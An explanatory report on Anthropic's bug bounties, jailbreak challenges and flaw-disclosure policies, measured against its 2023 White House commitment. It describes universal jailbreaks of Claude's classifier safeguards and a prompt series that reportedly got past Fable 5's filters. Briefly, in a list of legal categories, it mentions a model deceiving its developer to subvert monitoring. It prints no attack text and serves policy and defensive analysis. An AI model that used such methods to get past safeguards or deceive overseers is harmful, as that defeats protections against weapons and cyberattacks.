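# How Anthropic kept its 2023 White House promise on outside reporting of AI flaws, and how Stanford researchers scored it

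## What Anthropic promised in July 2023

In July 2023 Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, promised the White House that it would reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses in its AI systems. Researchers at Stanford, Brown and Harvard reviewed such promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025; "the Stanford review"). They gave Anthropic two points out of two for this promise, based on bounties and reporting rules that the company had made public by the end of 2024.

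The promise was one of eight that President Joe Biden's administration secured on July 21, 2023, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, reported for the Associated Press that the administration wanted something in place right away, before a longer effort to pass laws in Congress. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

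Two of the eight commitments concern the safety of products before release, two concern security, and four concern public trust. The promise on outside reporting is the fourth commitment and one of the two on security. The other, the third, is to keep model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from leaking or being stolen, which is work a company does internally. In the fourth, companies begin by acknowledging that AI systems may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming (testing by people who attack the system on purpose), and that outsiders may find what the company's own testers missed.

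### The wording

The fourth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the three-page text of the commitments, is headed "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The whole obligation is one sentence, which gives companies two ways to comply. They can set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage "the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", or they can "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs".

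A bug bounty program pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The company decides which systems people may attack, which kinds of flaws count and how much it pays for each. Many companies also run a vulnerability disclosure program, a published channel for reporting flaws, usually without payment. A disclosure program alone would probably not meet the fourth commitment, because bounties, contests and prizes all involve a reward. The White House set no minimum reward, so a single contest with a modest prize would satisfy the wording.

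"Responsible disclosure" is a security industry term for telling a company about a flaw privately and giving it time to fix the flaw before telling anyone else. The White House did not define the term or say how long the finder should wait. Even so, the term limits the promise, because a researcher who posts a flaw on social media the day they find it has no claim to a reward.

The phrase "unsafe behaviors" takes the commitment beyond ordinary software security. A security vulnerability is a flaw in software or infrastructure, such as a bug in Claude's website that lets one customer read another's conversations. A model vulnerability is a flaw in how the AI model itself behaves. If a cleverly worded request got Claude to explain how to produce a nerve agent, which it should refuse to do, that would be a model vulnerability even if every server and password were secure.

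Security vulnerabilities and model vulnerabilities need different fixes. Engineers can usually fix a security vulnerability by correcting the faulty code, then check that the attack no longer works. A model vulnerability often has no faulty line to correct, so the company has to retrain the model or add a filter, and a slightly reworded prompt may still get through. People who are good at finding one kind are not necessarily good at finding the other, so a bounty written for website bugs may not attract people who test a model's behavior.

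The word "or" lets a company choose either option, and only the first mentions unsafe behaviors. Because the second mentions only "AI systems", a company that already paid for bugs in its websites could add its chatbot application to the list of permitted targets, keep paying only for security vulnerabilities, and reasonably argue that it had kept its promise. The phrase "issues and vulnerabilities" in the heading suggests a broader reading, as does the remark about weaknesses that survive red-teaming, but neither rules out the narrower one.

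The administration described the same promise more ambitiously to the public. Its July 21 fact sheet, which AGORA's archive of AI policy documents reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), says the companies are committing to "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting" and that "a robust reporting mechanism" lets people find and fix problems quickly. The fourth commitment itself mentions neither speed nor robustness, so judging a company against the fact sheet holds it to a tougher standard.

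### Which Claude models it covers

A scope clause at the top further limits the commitments that mention particular models, which apply only to generative models "that are overall more powerful than the current industry ...". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

Claude 2 was Anthropic's leading model in July 2023, so the company had no public model within scope at the time. The duty to offer bounties for "systems within scope" would begin with the first Claude model that was stronger overall than every model the White House had named. Which later models count depends on the meaning of "current". If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and Anthropic's later flagship models all exceed it. If it means the day of each release, a new Claude model would count only if it beat every rival then on the market, so Anthropic's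 obligations would start and stop as the competition changed. The first reading seems much better, because the White House named the models it had in mind.

The administration changed this clause for the companies that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues point out that the later version covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company had produced. Anthropic signed the July version. The two versions give the same result for its flagship models, but they can differ for a smaller, cheaper Claude model, which may well surpass GPT-4, and so fall within the July clause, without surpassing Anthropic's own best model.

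The words "within scope" apply only to the first of the two options. The second, adding AI to an existing bounty, is easier but broader on paper, because a company that chooses it promises to include "AI systems" without any threshold of power.

### What the commitment leaves open

Much of what determines whether a reporting program is useful to an outsider is missing from the fourth commitment:

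- Nothing requires open access. A company may run its bounty by invitation, in which case a researcher without an invitation can find a serious flaw and have no right to a reward.
- Nothing sets a response time, either for acknowledging a report or for fixing the flaw.
- Nothing provides safe harbor, which is a company's promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research within its rules. Probing an AI system for flaws can look very much like abusing it, so this is a practical worry. Wang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Shayne Longpre and others, warn that researchers who fear legal reprisal may keep quiet.
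- Nothing requires a company to publish what outsiders found, or even how many reports it received.
- Nothing sets a deadline. The White House wrote that the companies were making their commitments "immediately", but it named no date by which a bounty had to exist.
- Nobody has the job of checking compliance.

The drafters seem to have left out a publication requirement deliberately, or at least they had examples to follow. The first commitment requires companies to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, and the sixth requires them to publish reports on major new models, including the results of adversarial testing. Because the commitment on outside reporting has no such requirement, a company could run an excellent bounty in private and keep its promise in full without the public being able to tell.

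On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller wrote that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. They quoted James Steyer, the head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who doubted from past experience that technology companies keep voluntary pledges. Two years later, Wang and colleagues similarly noted that the government had created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. They suggest that future commitments should require each company to publish a report, for example after six months, on the steps it took to keep each promise.

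### Whether the promise still stands

The companies set no end date for the commitments but said they intended to keep them in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

A change of president does not meet that condition. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies had made their commitments separately, and Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo them.

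The more serious candidate is California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin that calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. These requirements are similar to the first and sixth White House commitments. The framework must also describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights, which is the subject of the third commitment.

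There is little overlap on outside reporting. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two provisions that come close. Each transparency report must include a way for people to contact the developer, and an ordinary contact address would seem to be enough. The state's Office of Emergency Services must also set up a channel for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". Developers must report one within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

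But a critical safety incident is something much graver than a flaw. The law recognizes four kinds:

1. unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

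If a researcher discovers a way to get weapons instructions out of Claude and reports it before anyone uses it, the discovery is exactly what the fourth commitment covers, but it is not an incident under SB 53. The state office must review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public, but neither provision gives outsiders a reward. The law's whistleblower protections are for employees.

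The lapse clause was meant to cover the time until regulation arrived. Its wording does not rule out treating the eight commitments as a package, so that a law covering most of them ends them all. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the clause's purpose, because it would release companies from promises that no law had replaced.

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI does not end Anthropic's July 2023 promise on bounties, which remains in effect by its own terms in late 2026. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* presents bug bounties and coordinated disclosure as a core part of what the code expects. HackerOne has an interest in that reading because it sells such programs and hosts Anthropic's bounties. Even if that reading is right, the code is voluntary, as is the promise.

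### Anthropic's public tracking page

No official body monitors the promise, so the closest thing to a running account is a page that Anthropic maintains about itself. The company first called it "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" and later made it part of its Transparency Hub. Wang and colleagues cite the page as a good example for other companies because Anthropic listed its commitments there alongside the actions it had taken. They add that this does not show whether Anthropic met their standard or the White House's.

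In an archived copy marked as last updated on November 19, 2024, Anthropic (2024) listed the White House commitments fourth among eight sets of pledges. It also reported two private bug bounties on HackerOne, one for model safety issues and one for security vulnerabilities. But the text refers to the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so someone edited the page after November without changing the date.

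In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, posted on X that the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported the finding on March 6. A separate White House pledge against AI-generated sexual abuse imagery was still there. The removal came shortly after Trump revoked Biden's order, and around the same time some technology companies were deleting language on diversity from their websites, so it was natural to suspect a political motive.

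Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the thread that the removal didn't change anything of substance and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote. The archived copy could show the page either in the weeks before the removal or after the repair, and it doesn't show why the list disappeared. The reply matters more than the web page for the fourth commitment, because the promise never depended on Anthropic displaying it.

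By the version of July 23, 2026, Anthropic no longer used the word "private" to describe its HackerOne programs. It said they included bounties for security vulnerabilities and for vulnerabilities in its "classifier systems", the filters that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs. It also said that it uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary safety policy that may go beyond what the law requires.

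The page lists related commitments under each topic. Beside the bounties, it lists an international code of conduct from the G7 and an industry group called the Trusted Tech Alliance, but not the July 2023 commitments. This omission may mean little, because the archived copy also left them out beside the bounties, even though it listed them at the end. Clark's reply is better evidence that the company considers itself bound by them, though the reply was 21 months old by December 2026.

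## The bug bounties: who may take part, what is paid and what was found

Anthropic has paid outsiders for finding flaws in Claude's behavior since August 2024 at the latest, nearly always by invitation. The top reward has risen from $15,000 to $35,000, but the flaws that qualify seem to have narrowed to methods for getting weapons information out of the model. By May 2026 the company also had a public bounty for security vulnerabilities.

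| Program for model flaws | Who could enter | What they tested | Top reward | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bounty, running by August 2024 | Invited researchers | Claude models already released | Not stated | None |
| Bounty announced in August 2024 | Invited researchers | Prototype filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Challenge of February 3–10, 2025 | Anyone | Filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak |
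| May 2025 round | Invited researchers | Updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Several jailbreaks, counted together with other testing |
| CBRN bounty, mid-2026 | Invited researchers | Anthropic's current filters | $35,000 | None |

### When the first bounty began

Anthropic did not announce its first bounty for model flaws when the bounty began, but two of the company's statements narrow down the date. In autumn 2023 the British government asked Anthropic about nine areas of safety policy, including how it handled reports of vulnerabilities. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) places the answers in a letter dated October 5. The answer about vulnerabilities, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, describes a pilot in which AI developers would warn each other of serious risks. It refers to the White House commitments but does not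 mention a bounty.

In the other statement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024), Anthropic wrote that it had "to date" run an invite-only program with HackerOne that rewarded researchers for finding safety issues in its released models. The first bounty therefore probably began between October 2023 and August 2024, 11 weeks to just over a year after the promise. It could have begun earlier and been left out of the October letter, but a company answering a government's question about vulnerability reports would have had good reason to mention it.

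This first program is arguably the closest match to the July 2023 promise, because it covered safety issues in general and applied to models people were using. It is also the most obscure. Anthropic did not say in August 2024 how many people it had invited, what it had paid them or what they had found, and few outsiders seem to have known about the program. Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that no technology company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, even though the same article described Anthropic's news as an expansion of an existing bounty.

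### The August 2024 bounty

The expansion offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that consistently gets a model past its safeguards across many harmful requests. Anthropic was interested in jailbreaks that could expose serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Researchers with relevant experience had until August 16 to apply, and those selected would get access to unreleased safeguards.

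To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. A single lapse would earn nothing. Axios gave the example of a model revealing credit card details once, in a way nobody could repeat. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told the outlet there was broad recognition that people could jailbreak every deployed model to some extent. If so, paying for each isolated lapse would have meant paying for what the company already knew.

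Sellitto also said that many bounties at other companies excluded jailbreaks. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the commitments, supports this. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told the outlet that the bounties of Google, Microsoft and Meta left jailbreaks out. He thought these bounties still technically met the commitment because its language was so vague. Anthropic therefore did more than the loosest reading of the promise required. It cited the White House commitments in its announcement.

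### The test that nobody passed

The safeguards being tested were Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for Claude's inputs and outputs. To build them, Anthropic first writes a list of allowed and forbidden content. For example, the list allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude then generates many examples of both kinds of content, and Anthropic trains the filters on them.

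Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty that tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had two months to find a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on CBRN subjects. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. Anthropic had invited 405 people, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), so fewer than half took an active part.

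Under the all-or-nothing rule, a participant who got answers to nine questions would still have failed, so the filters may have let through quite a lot without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. The safeguards report is more informative. It states that nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's across most of the questions. Neither account gives a result for cyberattacks, which the August announcement also listed.

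The prototype was impractical for everyday use because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while adding 23.7 percent to the computing cost. People are a stronger test than automated attempts because they adapt when something fails, and they were able to try in February 2025.

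### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new filters. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on February 5 it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

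Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline because the method needed substantial changes for some questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the two entrants who had won neither, for a total of $55,000.

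HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants. Judging by Anthropic's breakdown, that seems to be the number who passed the first level, so more people may have tried. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Anthropic estimates that each successful entrant needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

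The conditions favored the attackers. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have blocked a method after spotting it. However, the filters it later put into its products were smaller than the ones in the challenge, and the company acknowledged that they might be less robust.

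On seven of the eight questions, the answers that got through contained, on average, fewer of the details Anthropic was looking for than an unguarded model's answers did. But participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so this gap probably overstates how much a jailbreak damages the model's usefulness.

### The May 2025 round

In May 2025 Anthropic returned to invite-only bounties. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on CBRN subjects against updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers from the earlier program took part, and new ones could apply. The round ended on May 18. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new invite-only bounty on its latest model, Claude Opus 4.

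The filters were part of AI Safety Level 3, the stricter protections that Anthropic applies when it cannot rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make CBRN weapons. In its report on those protections, Anthropic said rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with the top figure slightly above the advertised maximum. A jailbreak earned more if it worked on more questions and got better answers. The company calculated that someone who needed 50 hours to find an excellent jailbreak would make $520 an hour.

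Unlike the 2024 test, this round had reported successes. Anthropic wrote that before Claude Opus 4 came out, its bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "several" methods for extracting dangerous information. Most produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model would give, though this varied, and the company said it had effective remedies for all of them. The report does not separate the bounty's findings from those of other testers or give the total paid in rewards.

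Some competitors had no comparable bounty. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) reports that DeepSeek had no such bounty, Google DeepMind's excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's covered only privacy and security issues.

### The two bounties in 2026

Anthropic's security bounty was once private but is now public. Under the HackerOne rules of May 7, 2026, it covers the company's "infrastructure and code". Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to report those by email instead. The bounty does cover ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, because the fault lies in the software that is supposed to stop a command from running.

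Anyone may take part except people under American sanctions or living in a sanctioned country. Participants have to send a working demonstration that Anthropic can reproduce, and only the first person to report a flaw earns a reward. The only sums in the rules are two discretionary payments of $100, one for reports that lead Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation and one for flaws that a third party fixes. On the same day, Anthropic closed its older, unpaid disclosure program and directed people reporting flaws to the bounty.

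The bounty for model vulnerabilities is still open only by invitation or application. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum from mid-2026, it pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful biological questions. Applicants need relevant experience and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's similar bounty pays up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets answers to five biological questions, but it covers one model in one application and lasts only about three months.

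Anthropic's current bounty pays more than its original one but is apparently much narrower. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the bounty with reference to the company's classifier systems, while an earlier version referred to its models in general. A researcher who found that Claude reliably helped people commit fraud, for instance, would seem to have no paid program to enter. The original bounty for general safety issues may continue in private, but the 2026 description does not mention it.

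### The dispute over confidentiality

Participants in the CBRN bounty may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent", according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. Both know these programs well and have an interest in being free to publish what they find.

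Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main objection is that the confidentiality requirement has no end date. Responsible disclosure in software security usually means waiting a few months, but under Anthropic's terms a researcher could still need permission years after the fix. They argue that this protects the company's reputation more than it protects the public, because policymakers and users cannot learn how often the safeguards fail or how quickly the company repairs them.

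They also worry about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. It is unclear whether someone who reports such a method to Anthropic may then warn OpenAI or Google, or tell a government. Some skilled people may also refuse to sign, and would then have to either keep a discovery to themselves or post it online. The evidence offered for this is thin, largely internet forum comments about OpenAI's bounty, but the concern is reasonable.

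Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy has a serious purpose while a jailbreak still works. The closest Anthropic comes to publishing a reason for secrecy is the threat analysis in its safeguards report. The company expects somebody trying to build a weapon with Claude's help to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Finding a jailbreak reliable enough for that takes skill and time, which people may not need if somebody else has posted one. Anthropic therefore considers publicly available universal jailbreaks the most important threat. It can often adjust its filters within one to ten days, but fixing a more fundamental flaw can take weeks or months.

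There is also a case for keeping some details secret after a fix. Anthropic tested a quick repair, training its filters on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Some attacks still succeeded, so someone with the exact text of an old jailbreak might find a variation that works. They might also try it on another company's model.

But this doesn't justify banning all disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and the harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Those exceptions seem hard to argue against, because a developer can't block a jailbreak it doesn't know about.

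Anthropic is more open in its public security bounty, where it supports researchers' right to publish once they have agreed on the timing and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. It also aims to share details of flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, or once a patch is out if that is sooner.

Part of the difference is that engineers can usually fix a software bug completely. That doesn't fully explain it, because Anthropic also lets researchers publish jailbreaks from its unpaid program for cyberattack risks in Claude Fable 5, once they have coordinated the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to pressure on the company after the American government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended. It seems at least as likely that Anthropic treats the CBRN bounty differently because a biological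 weapon could do more harm than a cyberattack.

### Who decides what counts

Anthropic also grades the reports itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that participants in the CBRN bounty cannot see the criteria, and that one developer may have little interest in a flaw that another treats as severe. They add that companies have a reason to grade findings lower because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing.

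The outcome of the February 2025 challenge depended partly on grading. Four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and whether Anthropic reported four universal jailbreaks or one depended on how it defined "universal". The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to mark about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent on the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26 percent of results, and it rechecked the two participants who had stopped one level short.

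Anthropic paid two people who had won neither advertised prize, and it published its grader's errors. Nothing here suggests that it cheated anyone, but outsiders know about those errors only because Anthropic chose to reveal them. Its account of the May 2025 findings omits how many reports the company received or rejected.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria in enough detail for an expert in the field to judge a submission. This is awkward for biological weapons, because a full list of what makes an answer correct would itself be dangerous. Their other proposal avoids this problem by letting a researcher who disagrees with a grade appeal to an independent expert, who would check the finding in confidence. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

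## Reporting a flaw without an invitation, and whether anyone answers

Anyone can report a flaw to Anthropic without an invitation, but the terms depend on the kind of flaw. People who find security vulnerabilities get a submission form, a promised reply and some legal protection. Most people who find a way to make Claude misbehave are given only an email address. The exception is a program from mid-2026 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which covers only Claude Fable 5.

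| Flaw | Route open to anyone | Payment | Terms for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | Public bounty on HackerOne | Possible | Agree on timing with Anthropic |
| Cyberattack jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | Separate HackerOne program | None | Agree on timing with Anthropic |
| Any other model vulnerability | Email to usersafety@anthropic.com | None offered | None stated |

### Where a report goes

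Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), last updated on February 14, 2025, sets out the main rules. It covers technical flaws in the websites, applications and other internet-facing systems that Anthropic owns or controls. It does not cover suppliers' systems, even those under an Anthropic web address. It also excludes tricking employees, overloading servers, taking over other people's accounts and physical break-ins.

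The policy also excludes adversarial testing of the models and problems with what the models write, which together cover most model vulnerabilities. Anthropic still welcomes reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues at usersafety@anthropic.com. Until May 2026, Anthropic's copy of the policy on HackerOne gave a different address for these reports, so someone who read both versions could not tell which address to use.

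Security reports now go to the public bounty, though Anthropic said it would keep working through reports already submitted to the old disclosure program. Anthropic's contact file for people who find flaws in its website still lists the Responsible Disclosure Policy as the governing document, although the bounty has its own rules.

### What to send, and what comes back

A security report should include the type of flaw, its severity and location, the steps to reproduce it and any scripts or screenshots that prove it exists. Anthropic wants one flaw per report and asks researchers to mention any plans to publish. The stricter HackerOne version required a working demonstration, and Anthropic warned that it might close theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or written by an AI.

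A jailbreak report needs only enough detail for Anthropic to replicate the problem. That can be difficult because a prompt that works once may fail on the next try. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a standard form on which researchers would state how often the bad output appears, when they ran the test and which company policies it violates. Their article summarizes a paper by 34 authors from security, law, machine learning and other fields.

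Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days and to make "best efforts" to keep the researcher informed, but it sets no deadline for a fix. These promises do not clearly cover jailbreaks, which the policy excludes before giving an email address for reporting them. Someone who writes to that address may well get a quick answer, but Anthropic has not committed to one.

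Longpre and Appel think an email address alone is not enough. They want an interface where people can report flaws anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes the problem. It should also help the company sort urgent reports from trivial ones.

### Telling the public and other developers

Researchers who follow the policy must not tell anyone else about a security flaw until Anthropic notifies them in writing. As with the public bounty, Anthropic wants only to coordinate the timing. But the policy sets no date after which researchers may disclose a flaw without that notice, so a researcher who hears nothing has to keep waiting or risk losing the policy's protection.

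Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each one. This is useful because, as Longpre and Appel point out, similar AI systems often share flaws.

In 2023, Anthropic described to the British government a pilot in which developers would warn each other directly. It modeled the pilot on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a process that lets software companies, governments and researchers share flaws safely while someone fixes them. Anthropic said it would share what it learned with governments and other AI companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They want the public to know how much the members use it. An outsider who reports a jailbreak to one company currently can't easily tell whether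 the others will hear about it.

### Why researchers want safe harbor

Testing an AI system often means breaking its terms of service. Longpre and Appel cite bans on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which a company could interpret broadly enough to forbid common research methods. If a researcher doesn't report a flaw for fear of a lawsuit, the flaw stays in place, and the terms are unlikely to deter people who want to exploit it.

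Longpre and Appel therefore want companies to publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke those rules. Companies have some reason to be careful about this promise, because a person caught asking Claude for nerve agent instructions could later claim to be a researcher. Requiring people to promptly report what they find would solve much of this problem.

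Anthropic offers safe harbor for security research, promising not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. That means taking no more data than they need to prove a flaw exists, keeping none of it and not demanding payment. This protection is weaker than what Longpre and Appel propose because Anthropic alone decides whether researchers acted in good faith and doesn't promise to keep their accounts open. People who study Claude for a living may have more reason to worry about losing an account than about a lawsuit.

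The bigger gap concerns model vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that trying to get harmful answers from a model violates developers' usage policies, and that safe harbor may not apply because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels. Anthropic's policy fits that description. HackerOne listed Anthropic's old disclosure program as having the platform's "gold standard" safe harbor but left the entry for a separate AI safe harbor blank. The blank entry is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the policy's wording. Anthropic's written promise to protect researchers who probe its servers does not clearly cover those who test Claude for the "unsafe behaviors" named in the fourth commitment.

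### The program for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's most open channel for reporting jailbreaks followed a dispute with the US government. In June 2026 the Trump administration directed the company to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to very few customers because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 is a limited version of it. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, not just foreign nationals, but said the government's concern did not justify the order.

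The concern reportedly began with a jailbreak by Amazon researchers. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shortly afterward. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed the findings, told the newspaper that the researchers had used a series of prompts to get past Fable's safeguards. The model then produced material that could help find software vulnerabilities, and test scripts that someone could develop into working demonstrations of an attack.

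More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the administration to reverse its decision. In their letter, quoted by the Associated Press, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The government lifted the restrictions at the start of July. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the incident had shown that the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks and respond to them.

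Anthropic then opened a HackerOne program for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, but the program is more useful to an uninvited researcher than the invite-only bounties.

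It is also narrow. Anthropic's cyber filters do not cover ordinary fraud and scams, for instance, and the company does not treat getting Claude to reveal its hidden instructions as a cybersecurity risk. Reports about fraud would still have to go to the general email address.

### How Anthropic would rate a cyber jailbreak

Along with the program, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four points:

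- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on;
- how easily someone who knows the method can turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain the method.

The combined score gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the scoring stops at 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

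Anthropic can raise the calculated level, for example if a jailbreak has no quick fix, but cannot lower it. This only partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's objection that companies have a reason to grade findings too low, because Anthropic also assigns the initial scores.

The last of the four points is how easy a jailbreak is to obtain. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a researcher who behaves responsibly may receive a lower rating for the same discovery. This matters little while the program is unpaid, but if Anthropic ever used the scale to set rewards, it would penalize the people it most wants to hear from.

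### Jailbreaks involving weapons

No equally open program covers CBRN weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher who is turned down for a CBRN bounty, or who will not accept its confidentiality terms, has nowhere to report a jailbreak safely. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, where the usersafety address accepts jailbreaks of any kind. But people who write to that address have no guarantee of a reply, no clear legal protection and no terms for publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that, when dealing with AI companies, they have needed personal contacts to bring findings to the right team's attention.

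Barton-Cooper and Gleave's example of an unanswered email involves xAI, now SpaceXAI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. He and Gleave do not report a similar silence from Anthropic. They suspect that fear of liability may discourage companies from replying, since a record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. This is possible, but an understaffed safety team could also explain the lack of a reply.

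The danger of weapons information is a good reason to limit what people publish, but not who can report a flaw, because the person reporting it already has the jailbreak. A stronger objection is that an open program could attract many weak reports that only a small number of experts could check. To address this, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organization that would verify researchers' identities, grade their findings and notify every affected company.

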